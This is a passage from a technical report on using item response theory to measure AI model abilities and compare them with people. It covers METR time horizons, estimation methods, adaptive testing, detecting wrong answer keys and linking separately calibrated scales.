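The crucial assumption is that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI models. This was broadly true in the original data, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in average success. But tasks that take people similar amounts of time can still differ a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The relation between time and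 difficulty also changes with the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models to test the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and, in one version, also let each task be harder or easier than its human time predicts. Difficulty for AI models was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both new versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a version of METR's formula with one shared slope,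 on all 12 measures used.

Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the skill estimates from their second version and found, surprisingly, that the results nearly matched the horizons from the simpler formula. So METR's graph may track skill well even where the conversion into hours is inaccurate.

A poorly chosen curve can lower a model's estimated ability when its results improve. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. With no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve, the shallower slope moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but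 nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

METR tried several remedies, including a ceiling of 99.5% and a single slope for all AI models. The single slope, which amounts to a Rasch model with known difficulties, predicted unseen tasks best. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

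*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulties from AI models' answers with a 2PL model, then uses METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time. This gives results in human time without assuming that each task's human time is its difficulty.

### Answer probabilities and partial scores

Many results fall between right and wrong. An AI model may give the correct option a probability of 0.7, or a summary may score 0.6 out of 1. Rounding these values to 0 or 1 loses information.

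Takayama and Shimizu keep the 2PL curve but let it predict the average response, which can be any number from 0 to 1. If μ is the curve's prediction and q the observed response, they choose the parameters that minimize the sum of

−[q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)]

The Bernoulli likelihood is the usual choice for answers scored right or wrong. It isn't a true likelihood for fractional scores, but the estimates are still valid if the model's average score, μ, is correct. The same analysis can therefore include AI models that report probabilities and those that report only answers.

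In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 test takers with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the question estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The simulated probabilities were less noisy by design, so real gains could be smaller. Adding a few test takers with right-or-wrong answers to a group with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise responses equal weight.

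Their real data show a bigger problem. Of 6,544 entries for AI models on MMLU, 22 had both probabilities from one leaderboard and right-or-wrong answers from another. The right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher skill. An AI model that puts 55% on the right option every time has an average probability of 0.55 but gets every question right. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the answer, much of the difference disappeared. Human baselines normally record only the chosen answer, so a comparison with people should convert the AI model's probabilities in the same way. (The 2PL also has no floor. An AI model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets 0.25 on everything, which on questions with a = 1 and b = 0 counts as a skill of −1.10.)

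*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) models partial scores, such as the quality of a translation, with a normal distribution. Its mean μ follows the Rasch curve, and its variance is kμ(1 − μ), where the constant k measures how noisy the scores are. The variance is largest when μ is 0.5 and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, as it does for right-or-wrong answers. A beta distribution, unlike a normal one, can't produce scores outside the range from 0 to 1, but it needs a workaround for scores of exactly 0 or 1.

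They tested this with 21 AI models on five benchmarks, choosing questions adaptively to rank models left out of the calibration. Using 2% of the questions, they reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for the same share chosen at random. However, the fit was often poor. In six of nine combinations of benchmark and scoring method, the variance formula did worse than assuming a constant variance. The rankings were mostly still accurate, and high-confidence predictions about which of two models was better were right 99% of the time.

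For a benchmark of plain-language summaries, Balkır and colleagues rescaled each question's scores so that the lowest AI score became 0 and the highest became 1. Adding people would need more care, because a person who wrote a better summary than every AI model would score above 1, and the response curve can't exceed 1.

Xu and colleagues use the length of an AI model's written reasoning as extra evidence, much as psychometricians use the time a student takes. Their response model has one curve for right answers and another for the logarithm of the reasoning length, and it estimates how strongly skill and length are correlated across AI models. In their data, more skilled models wrote longer reasoning. After fitting the response model to 100 AI models, they predicted the answers of 28 others on competition mathematics with an average error of 0.183, against 0.269 for a response model that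 used only right and wrong answers. But overconfident predictions can lower this error. If the true chance of success is 70%, predicting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives 0.30.

The method can also rank an AI model above one with more right answers. On the 30 problems of AIME25, one version of Qwen3-30B solved 15 and another solved 14 but wrote longer reasoning, and Xu and colleagues' method ranked the second one higher. They acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard questions wrong. Comparing AI models with people is also difficult because a person's working time and a model's word count have no common unit, and a bonus for length would go only to the models.

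## Fitting the model: skill estimates, their error and faulty questions

Fitting a response model is circular because the estimates of skill and difficulty depend on each other. Statisticians have three main ways to handle this. The choice among them matters most when there are few test takers or when someone answers every question correctly.

### Joint, marginal and Bayesian estimation

Joint estimation alternates between estimating skills and difficulties. It starts with a rough skill estimate for each test taker, such as the log odds of their percent correct. It holds those skills fixed and finds the difficulty that best explains the answers to each question. It then holds the difficulties fixed, re-estimates the skills, resets the zero point and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Takayama and Shimizu fit their 2PL this way. They warn that the procedure may not reach the best solution,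 because skill and discrimination are multiplied together in the formula. The Rasch model doesn't have this problem because its formula has no such product.

In their simulations, the error in the question parameters shrank with the square root of the number of test takers, and the error in skill shrank with the square root of the number of questions. Running 100 models on ten times as many questions therefore gives more precise estimates of the models' skill but leaves each question's difficulty as uncertain as before.

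Joint estimation also exaggerates the differences in difficulty between questions. For example, suppose a test has two questions, and 73% of the test takers who get exactly one right get the first one. Under the Rasch model, the second question is 1 logit harder. But joint estimation gives all these test takers a skill halfway between the two difficulties, and at that skill the questions must be 2 logits apart for 73% to get the first one right. Adding test takers doesn't reduce the exaggeration, because each one adds another unknown skill, but adding questions does. With 40 questions, the exaggeration is only about 3%.

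Marginal estimation avoids this by leaving individual skills out of the first stage. It treats the test takers as a sample from a population, usually one whose skills follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and finds the difficulties that make the answers most probable, averaged over that distribution. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual algorithm, expectation-maximization. The algorithm uses the current difficulties to calculate how probable each skill level is for each test taker, re-estimates the difficulties with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. If 30% of such a population get a question right, its estimated difficulty is about 1.0, compared with 0.85 if everyone is treated as having average skill.

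*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes this algorithm as slow and numerically unstable on large benchmarks, and proposes an alternative. For comparisons with people, the assumption that skill follows a normal curve is a bigger worry, because the distribution for a mixed group of people and AI models may well have two peaks. It is safer to give each group its own average and spread, provided the two groups share enough questions to estimate them.

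Bayesian estimation puts a prior on the question parameters as well. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) had only 102 models, so they fitted a 2PL with priors on all parameters. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameter values instead of finding a single best one.

A prior affects estimates most when data are scarce. If five test takers with a skill of 0 all fail a question, the best-fitting difficulty without a prior is infinite, because making the question harder always makes five failures more likely. With a normal prior on difficulty (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the most probable difficulty is 1.2. If 50 such test takers all fail, it rises to 2.8.

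### Perfect scores

The same thing happens to a test taker who gets everything right. The maximum-likelihood skill is the one at which the expected score equals the actual score, and no finite skill gives an expected score of exactly 40 out of 40. If all the questions have difficulty 0, the probability of a perfect score is 14% at a skill of 3, 48% at 4 and 76% at 5, and it keeps rising as skill increases.

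Software will still give an estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. With the normal prior above, a perfect score on these 40 questions gives a skill of 2.65, and doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it to 3.73. Weighted likelihood, a correction for bias that *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses for models with extreme scores, gives 4.39. It would be more honest to report a lower limit of about 2.6, since a perfect score has less than a 5% chance below that skill. The answers set no upper limit.

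Priors can also distort a comparison between people and models when nobody has a perfect score, because people answer fewer questions. Suppose a person gets 9 out of 10 right and an AI model gets 900 out of 1,000 right, all at difficulty 0. Maximum likelihood estimates both skills at 2.20. With the normal prior, the person's most probable skill is 1.24 and the model's is 2.17, so the prior alone gives the model a lead of 0.93 logits. Estimating the average of the whole human group directly, with a prior centered on that group, avoids most of this distortion.

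### Information and the ceiling

The standard errors earlier in the report came from the information in each answer, which is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answer. In the Rasch model, the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so the information does too. It is highest, at 0.25, when the test taker has an even chance of answering correctly. In the 2PL, the information is a²P(1 − P), so doubling a question's discrimination, a, quadruples this maximum.

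If a test taker answers 100 questions whose difficulty equals their skill, the total information is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.20. If their skill is 3 logits above the difficulty of every question, P is 0.953, each answer provides only 0.045 units of information, and the standard error rises to 0.47.

| Skill above the questions, in logits | Expected score | Standard error with 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
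|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.75 | 1,415 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.23 | 3,760 |

(The last row is optimistic. At 5 logits above the questions, the test taker has a 51% chance of a perfect score, for which maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate.)

If a benchmark is too easy for a model, it can still show that the model is ahead of people, but not by how much. Suppose a person's skill matches the difficulty of a benchmark's 100 questions and a model is 3 logits above them. The standard error of the gap is 0.51 logits, so its 95% range runs from about 2 to 4 logits. The benchmark could hardly distinguish this model from one half a logit better. Adding easy questions is a very inefficient way to narrow that range, and safety assessments in particular often lack hard ones.

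Harder questions help only if at least one test taker used for calibration (estimating the questions' parameters) can answer them. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no model answered correctly all get, in effect, the same maximum difficulty. Stronger new models soon start answering some of those questions, but the old calibration doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. The researchers recommend refitting regularly with data from newer models.

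Wrong answer keys also matter most near the ceiling. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 98 if two keys are wrong, which puts its estimated skill 3.89 logits above the questions' difficulty. If four keys are wrong, it scores 96 and the estimate drops to 3.18. In the middle of the scale, a difference of two answers changes the estimate by only about 0.08 logits.

### Shorter tests

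A question that is much too easy or too hard for the test taker gives almost no information about their skill, so a test can be much shorter if it adapts to them. The computer starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates the skill estimate after each answer, and picks the question that gives the most information at the new estimate. It stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

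*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* tested a system of this kind, ATLAS, on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Li and colleagues fitted a 3PL to between 3,467 and 4,680 AI models, calibrating the questions in batches and then putting the batches on one scale. They tried the adaptive test on 386 to 521 other models. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative and uses at least 30 questions. The table shows the results under ATLAS's strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1. The skill error is the average distance between ATLAS's skill estimate and the estimate based on all the questions. The accuracy error is the average distance between the predicted and actual percent correct on the full set. ATLAS makes this prediction from the answers it has and, for the remaining questions, from the fitted curves.

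| Benchmark | Questions available | Questions ATLAS asked | Skill error, ATLAS | Skill error, 100 random questions | Accuracy error in points, ATLAS | Accuracy error in points, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
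| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The method leaves out 89% to 99% of the questions. But for estimating only the percent correct on GSM8K, 100 random questions work better. The errors in the skill estimates are also larger than the stopping rule implies. A standard error of 0.1 should mean an average error of about 0.08, but on three benchmarks the average error is nearly twice that. The reference estimates account for part of this difference. When Li and colleagues computed them with a Bayesian method instead of weighted likelihood, the average error on HellaSwag fell from 0.157 to 0.087.

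Another likely reason is that adaptive tests select questions that look highly discriminating, and some of those look that way only by chance. On AdvBench, such questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in new data. A drop that large would make the true standard error about 3.6 times the stated one. Priors raised the share kept to 68%, which would make the true standard error 1.5 times the stated one.

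ATLAS also became less accurate on newer models. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones, which gave a skill error of 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split. Holding out the whole Mixtral family raised the error only slightly, to 0.091. People presumably differ from the calibration models much more than Mixtral models do.

Hofmann and colleagues built a similar system, Fluid Benchmarking, to follow models during training. They tested saved versions of six models on six benchmarks and measured, among other things, how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten random questions scored by percent correct, the average distance was 20.0. Scoring ten random questions with the 2PL reduced it to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the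 three distances were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so the advantage almost disappears on long tests.

Adaptive selection reduced fluctuations in the results between training checkpoints more than 2PL scoring alone did. With 100 questions, it cut an index of these fluctuations from 19.8 to 6.1, while 2PL scoring alone reduced it to 17.8. The number of questions needed for a fixed precision rose from about 20 early in one training run to more than 80 midway through, which suggests that any fixed test length is longer than needed at some stages or too short at others.

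Both systems need every question calibrated in advance. Truong and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. They use the language model Llama-3-8B to convert each question into 4,096 numbers, then fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from them. On 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting results on new kinds of tasks.

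Truong and colleagues also report that adaptive testing reaches 95% reliability with an average of 53% fewer questions than random selection, and up to 86% fewer. These savings are a best case because they come from 200 simulated test takers whose answers follow the Rasch model exactly. Adaptive testing also needed a large question bank. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, 31 questions were enough to reach the target reliability when chosen from a large bank, but not from a small one.

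These methods help most when testing people, since their time is usually the main constraint. But an adaptive test gives a person and a model different questions, so difficulty no longer cancels out of the comparison. The comparison is then valid only if the calibrated difficulties are right for both. A formula trained on models' answers predicts how hard a question is for models, and would have to be trained on human answers to predict how hard it is for people.

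### Finding wrong answer keys

Stronger test takers do better than weaker ones on a sound question. If they do worse, the answer key may be wrong, so that their correct answers are marked as errors. The fitted curve for such a question has very low or negative discrimination, or a low ceiling on the chance of success.

Hofmann and colleagues found that adaptive tests automatically avoid most questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions tend to have low discrimination and so provide little information about skill. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabeled ones on average, while a set chosen by their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, contained 0.01.

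*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* searches for wrong answer keys directly. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Four of these ask which of several AI responses is best, and the other three test facts and mathematics. For each question, they fitted one curve with a ceiling of 1, where a strong enough model always agrees with the key, and another with a ceiling of 0, where it never does. They flag the question if the second curve fits the answers better.

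Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had either a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% of the keys were wrong, excluding questions with no clear best answer. In one question with a wrong key, the response marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building the benchmark, such as marking a response as correct because it met a length requirement. Others were copied from older benchmarks.

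These precision figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgments about which keys were wrong, made after it read strong models' arguments for both sides. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions, but that doesn't rule out a mistake that many strong models share. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, the method flagged six of 165 questions that Land and Bikel assume to be correct. On these, weak models' answers looked like guesses, while strong models converged on the same tempting wrong option. The answers alone can't distinguish this pattern from a wrong key, so Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its key. Skilled people's answers would be especially helpful for these questions, because people are less likely to share the models' mistake.

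The method also needs a fairly large panel of models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious questions stayed at 97% with 57 models but fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Wrong keys can help identify models that may have seen the answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Skill alone can't easily explain that gap. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

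### A larger study with fewer models

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, but with only 12 models. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks. One estimates a model's skill from its identity, and the other estimates a question's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling from the question's identity. The four-parameter formula combines these estimates into the model's chance of answering correctly. PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of held-out answers, compared with 72% for the same formula fitted by maximum likelihood.

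The parameters of individual questions are much less reliable. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 questions share a pattern with another question, and nothing in the data justifies giving those questions different parameters. Zhou and colleagues found that the parameters stayed fairly stable when they refitted with only some of the questions (correlations of 0.74 to 0.95). Refitting with different AI models would be a harder test, because the error in question parameters depends mainly on the number of test takers.

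Their broader findings are more convincing. Question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, had skills well above 3.0. Today's models presumably exceed these difficulties by even more. Zhou and colleagues also found low ceilings on many questions in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, which they attribute to vague or flawed questions. With 12 models, though, a low ceiling may mean that a question was too hard for all of them.

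They then selected the 1,000 most informative questions and compared the resulting ranking of strong models with rankings based on human preferences. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when all the questions were used. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models in which the rankings agree on 20 of 21 pairs with the selected questions and 13 with all of them. When weak models were included, the correlation rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. Choosing informative questions helped to separate the strong models, but seven models are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere.

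### When pruning biases the comparison

Analysts routinely delete questions that don't separate the models. Li and colleagues drop those that more than 95% of models get right and those whose results barely correlate with the total score. Land and Bikel drop questions on which every generative model gives the same answer, and Truong and colleagues also remove questions with identical results. These deletions do little harm when the goal is to rank models. If the Rasch model held exactly for people and AI models together, the deletions wouldn't bias a comparison between the two either, because skill estimates wouldn't depend on which questions remain.

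The deleted questions can be the ones on which people and models differ most. Suppose people and models both get 60% on 80 questions, while on another 20 every model fails and people get 80%. The full scores are 64% for people and 48% for models. Because the 20 questions don't separate the models from one another, a filter based on the models' answers removes them, and both groups then score 60%. The filter can also hide an advantage for the models. If every model gets the 20 questions right and people get half of them, the full scores are 68% for models and 58% for people, but both groups again score 60% after filtering.

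Pruning can also change what a test measures. In Takayama and Shimizu's fit of MMLU, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions and 58 of the 100 college mathematics questions had zero discrimination. A filter based on this fit would delete about half of these questions, though they may still separate strong human students from weak ones.

Deleting flagged questions without review also favors the models. About 19% of the 874 questions that Land and Bikel flagged (some 166) had neither a wrong answer key nor an unclear answer. Strong models tend to get these questions wrong, so deleting them would remove real errors from the models' record.

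A fair comparison should therefore use the same questions for both groups, and delete a question for low information only if it doesn't help distinguish people from each other, models from each other, or people from models. Experts should check suspicious answer keys without knowing which group a correction would help. With only 25 human answers per question, as in HumanVQA, the discrimination estimates for people are too rough to be much help in deciding whether to delete a question, so it is usually better to keep it and report the result with and without it.

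## Linking scales that were calibrated separately

People's answers and AI models' answers often come from separate projects and are calibrated on separate scales, with zeros that depend on who took each test. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports an experiment in which one test taker's estimate moved by 69% of the spread in scores when the researchers changed the other test takers but kept the same questions. Linking converts skills and difficulties from one scale to the other.

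### Equating and weaker kinds of linking

Equating, the strictest kind of linking, aims to make scores interchangeable, so that it doesn't matter which version of a test someone took. Both versions must measure the same skill with the same precision. Converting a score to the other scale and back must return the original score, and the conversion must be the same whichever group of test takers the analyst uses to estimate it. Two versions of an exam written to the same specification can come close to meeting these conditions.

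According to *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026), exam boards link versions of an exam by either giving them to groups they assume are equally able or adding anchor questions that everyone answers. If they can do neither, they can adjust for background information such as school grades. This assumes that people with the same grades would have the same distribution of scores on a version, whichever group they belong to. It is hard to think of background information that would justify a similar assumption for people and AI models, because a model and a lawyer with the same bar exam score may have very little else in common.

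Concordance is weaker than equating. It matches scores that have the same rank in some population, even if the tests don't measure quite the same thing. Published tables do this for the SAT and the ACT. Prediction is weaker still, because it isn't reversible. If two tests correlate at 0.8, someone 2 standard deviations above average on the first is predicted to score 1.6 above average on the second. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 rather than 2.

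Comparisons between people and models almost never qualify as equating, because people's scores are usually less precise and a conversion worked out from models' answers may be wrong for people. Usually the most one can do is link both groups to one scale, and the result should include the error in that link.

### Shifting and stretching a scale

Suppose one calibration uses people's answers and the other uses models' answers, and the two share four anchor questions:

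| Anchor | Difficulty on the people's scale | Difficulty on the models' scale | Difference | Models' scale after a leak | Difference after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If we ignore the leak for now, every anchor is 0.8 logits higher on the models' scale. Subtracting 0.8 converts a model's skill to the people's scale, so a skill of 1.5 becomes 0.7. This mean shift is the only adjustment needed under the Rasch model, because that model fixes the scale's unit and leaves only its zero point free.

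In the 2PL the unit is free as well. If each calibration sets the standard deviation of its own test takers to 1, and the models vary more than the people do, then one unit on the models' scale covers more skill. The mean-sigma method allows for this by stretching the scale as well as shifting it:

θ* = Aθ + B

Here θ is a skill on the models' scale and θ* is the same skill on the people's scale. A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties on the people's scale divided by their standard deviation on the models' scale. B is the anchors' mean difficulty on the people's scale minus A times their mean on the models' scale. In the example A = 1 and B = −0.8. Difficulties convert by the same formula, and each discrimination is divided by A, which leaves every predicted chance of success as it was. (A related method, mean-mean, gets A from the anchors' average discriminations instead.)

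A standard deviation calculated from four numbers is unreliable, so with few anchors it is safer to fit the Rasch model and only shift.

### Matching whole curves

Mean-sigma uses only the difficulties, and in the 2PL and 3PL these can be badly estimated even when the fitted curve is good. For example, one question might have a = 0.5 and b = 4, and another a = 0.6 and b = 3.4. For test takers with skills between −1 and 1, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point, so the answers can hardly distinguish them. But the difficulties differ by 0.6, which mean-sigma would treat as a real difference.

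Characteristic-curve methods avoid this by choosing the A and B that bring the anchors' curves from the two calibrations as close together as possible. Haebara's method sums the squared differences between each anchor's two curves over all anchors and skill levels. The Stocking-Lord method adds the anchors' curves together to get the expected score on the whole anchor set, then compares the totals. Differences in opposite directions on two anchors can cancel out in the Stocking-Lord total, so Haebara's method is better for detecting problems with single anchors. *Equalização das escalas NESSCA e SARA* (2020), which links two rating scales for a neurological disease, describes the usual trade-off, in which analysts choose the mean-based methods for simplicity and the curve methods for robustness.

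*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) extends a Haebara-type link by giving more weight to anchors with more answers. It also repeats the link for each plausible set of question parameters from a Bayesian fit, so that the final estimates include uncertainty about the link.

Curve methods are the best choice when both calibrations have enough answers to estimate discriminations. A human baseline with 25 answers per question doesn't.

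### Fixing known parameters, or fitting everything at once

Analysts who still have the raw answers can keep the anchors' parameters fixed at their values from the first calibration while estimating those of the new questions. This puts the new questions on the old scale, so nothing needs to be converted afterwards.

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 395 models and six benchmarks, adding one benchmark at a time. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the method predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error didn't grow as benchmarks were added. The rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, the same as when everything was refitted at each step. The plain average of 100 random questions reached 0.91. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, all three methods reached 0.98 with 100 questions per subject, so the response model didn't improve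 the ranking there.

Fixing parameters is the right choice when published results must not change, but it makes errors in the first calibration permanent. A difficulty estimated from 25 people has a standard error of at least 0.4 logits, and fixing it treats it as exact. The method also needs anchors near the skill level being measured. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) attaches newly written questions to a fixed set of Rasch-calibrated anchors, and reports that skill estimates become imprecise for models outside the range the original panel covered. It addresses this by generating new questions near such a model's level and adding them to the scale.

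The alternative is to put all the answers in one response matrix and fit a single model to it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this to keep its capability measure comparable over two and a half years. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an index, but rescales it whenever it revises the benchmarks, so the paper instead fits one response model to the whole table of benchmark scores and sets the zero at GPT-4o of May 2024.

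The matrix can be very sparse. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled only 10% of the cells. It treated each benchmark as a single question and fitted a curve to its scores, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Using the full pool instead of ten well-known benchmarks raised the average rank correlation with held-out benchmarks from 0.80 to 0.84.

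A joint fit uses all the evidence and is normally the most precise. But each refit can change old results, and it needs everyone's raw data. It also forces one response model on all the groups, so if people's answers don't follow the curves that suit AI models, the misfit spreads to the whole scale instead of showing up as inconsistencies between anchors.

### One leaked anchor

Suppose anchor 3 gets into the models' training data and becomes 2 logits easier for them, as in the last two columns of the table. The average difference falls from 0.8 to 0.3. An analyst using the mean shift then subtracts 0.3 from each model's skill instead of 0.8, so every model gains 0.5 logits on the people's scale, even if its skill was estimated entirely from other questions. In the earlier example the model led the person by 1.15 logits, so an error of this size would be over 40% of the lead.

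Mean-sigma goes wrong in a different way. The leak also spreads out the anchors' difficulties on the models' scale, which lowers A to 0.57:

| Skill on the models' scale | Correct skill on the people's scale | Mean shift after the leak | Mean-sigma after the leak | Median shift after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

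The mean shift at least preserves the gaps between models, while mean-sigma shrinks them by 43%, flattering weak models and penalizing strong ones.

Matching curves helps little. If all four anchors have a discrimination of 1 and all skill levels count equally, Haebara's method with the unit held fixed still moves every score by 0.48, because squaring the differences between curves gives the one outlying anchor a lot of influence. Using absolute differences instead reduces this error to zero. The median of the four anchors' differences in difficulty, 0.8, is just as resistant to the outlier and much easier to compute.

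But the median only works if most anchors are sound, and we can't establish that from the answers alone. The data would fit equally well if anchor 3 had stayed the same and the other three had become 2 logits harder for models. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) works through a similar case, in which the analyst picks the one bad question as the anchor. That question then looks unchanged because the analysis assumes it is, the second group's estimated average skill rises by 0.8, and the sound questions appear biased in the opposite direction. This analysis predicts exactly the same answers as one anchored on a sound question. Concluding that one anchor leaked therefore requires an assumption, though often a reasonable one.

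If all four anchors leak and become 2 logits easier, they still agree perfectly with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. The average difference becomes −1.2, and every model's estimated ability rises by 2 logits.

### Linking through shared models

When the anchors are models that answered both sets of questions, any difference in their average estimated skill between the two calibrations must come from the scales, provided both sets measure the same skill. The formulas are the same as before, with the models' skills in place of the questions' difficulties.

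For its adaptive test ATLAS, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* splits the HellaSwag questions into 50 batches of at least 100, because fitting them all at once would have been too slow. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of questions, so 50 equal batches take about 1/2,500 of the time. The other four benchmarks needed between 6 and 12 batches. All the calibration models had answered every question, so Li and colleagues could link the batches through the models' skills. They use mean-sigma to match the average and spread of those skills in each batch to the common scale, then apply the same conversion to the batch's question parameters.

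This is about as easy as linking gets. With thousands of shared test takers, the random error in the link is negligible, and because the same models took every batch, the separate scales should nearly agree before any conversion. Human exams can rarely give every batch to the same people, because people get tired and learn as they go.

Shared models have one big advantage over shared questions, which is that a model with frozen weights can't learn questions that leak after its release, though it may have seen older ones in training. But companies withdraw models. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

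### Two versions of METR's task set

That revision is a good test of whether shared models can link two versions of a benchmark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, with 73 added and 15 removed. METR also changed the definition or the human time estimate of 53 tasks, so only 102 of the original tasks carried over unchanged, and it moved to new software for running the tests.

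A constant shift would mean multiplying every old time horizon by the same number. The seven models with both estimates don't fit that pattern:

| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
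| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026, fitted a straight line to the logarithms of seven models' old and new horizons. If the logarithms differed only by a constant shift, the slope would be 1. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a constant shift doesn't convert old horizons to new ones. At this slope, a model whose horizon is twice another's on the old tasks has a horizon about 2.3 times the other's on the new tasks.

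The January figures in the table give a steeper slope, 1.26, probably because a curve-fitting mistake had lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened those of weak models. METR corrected the mistake in March.

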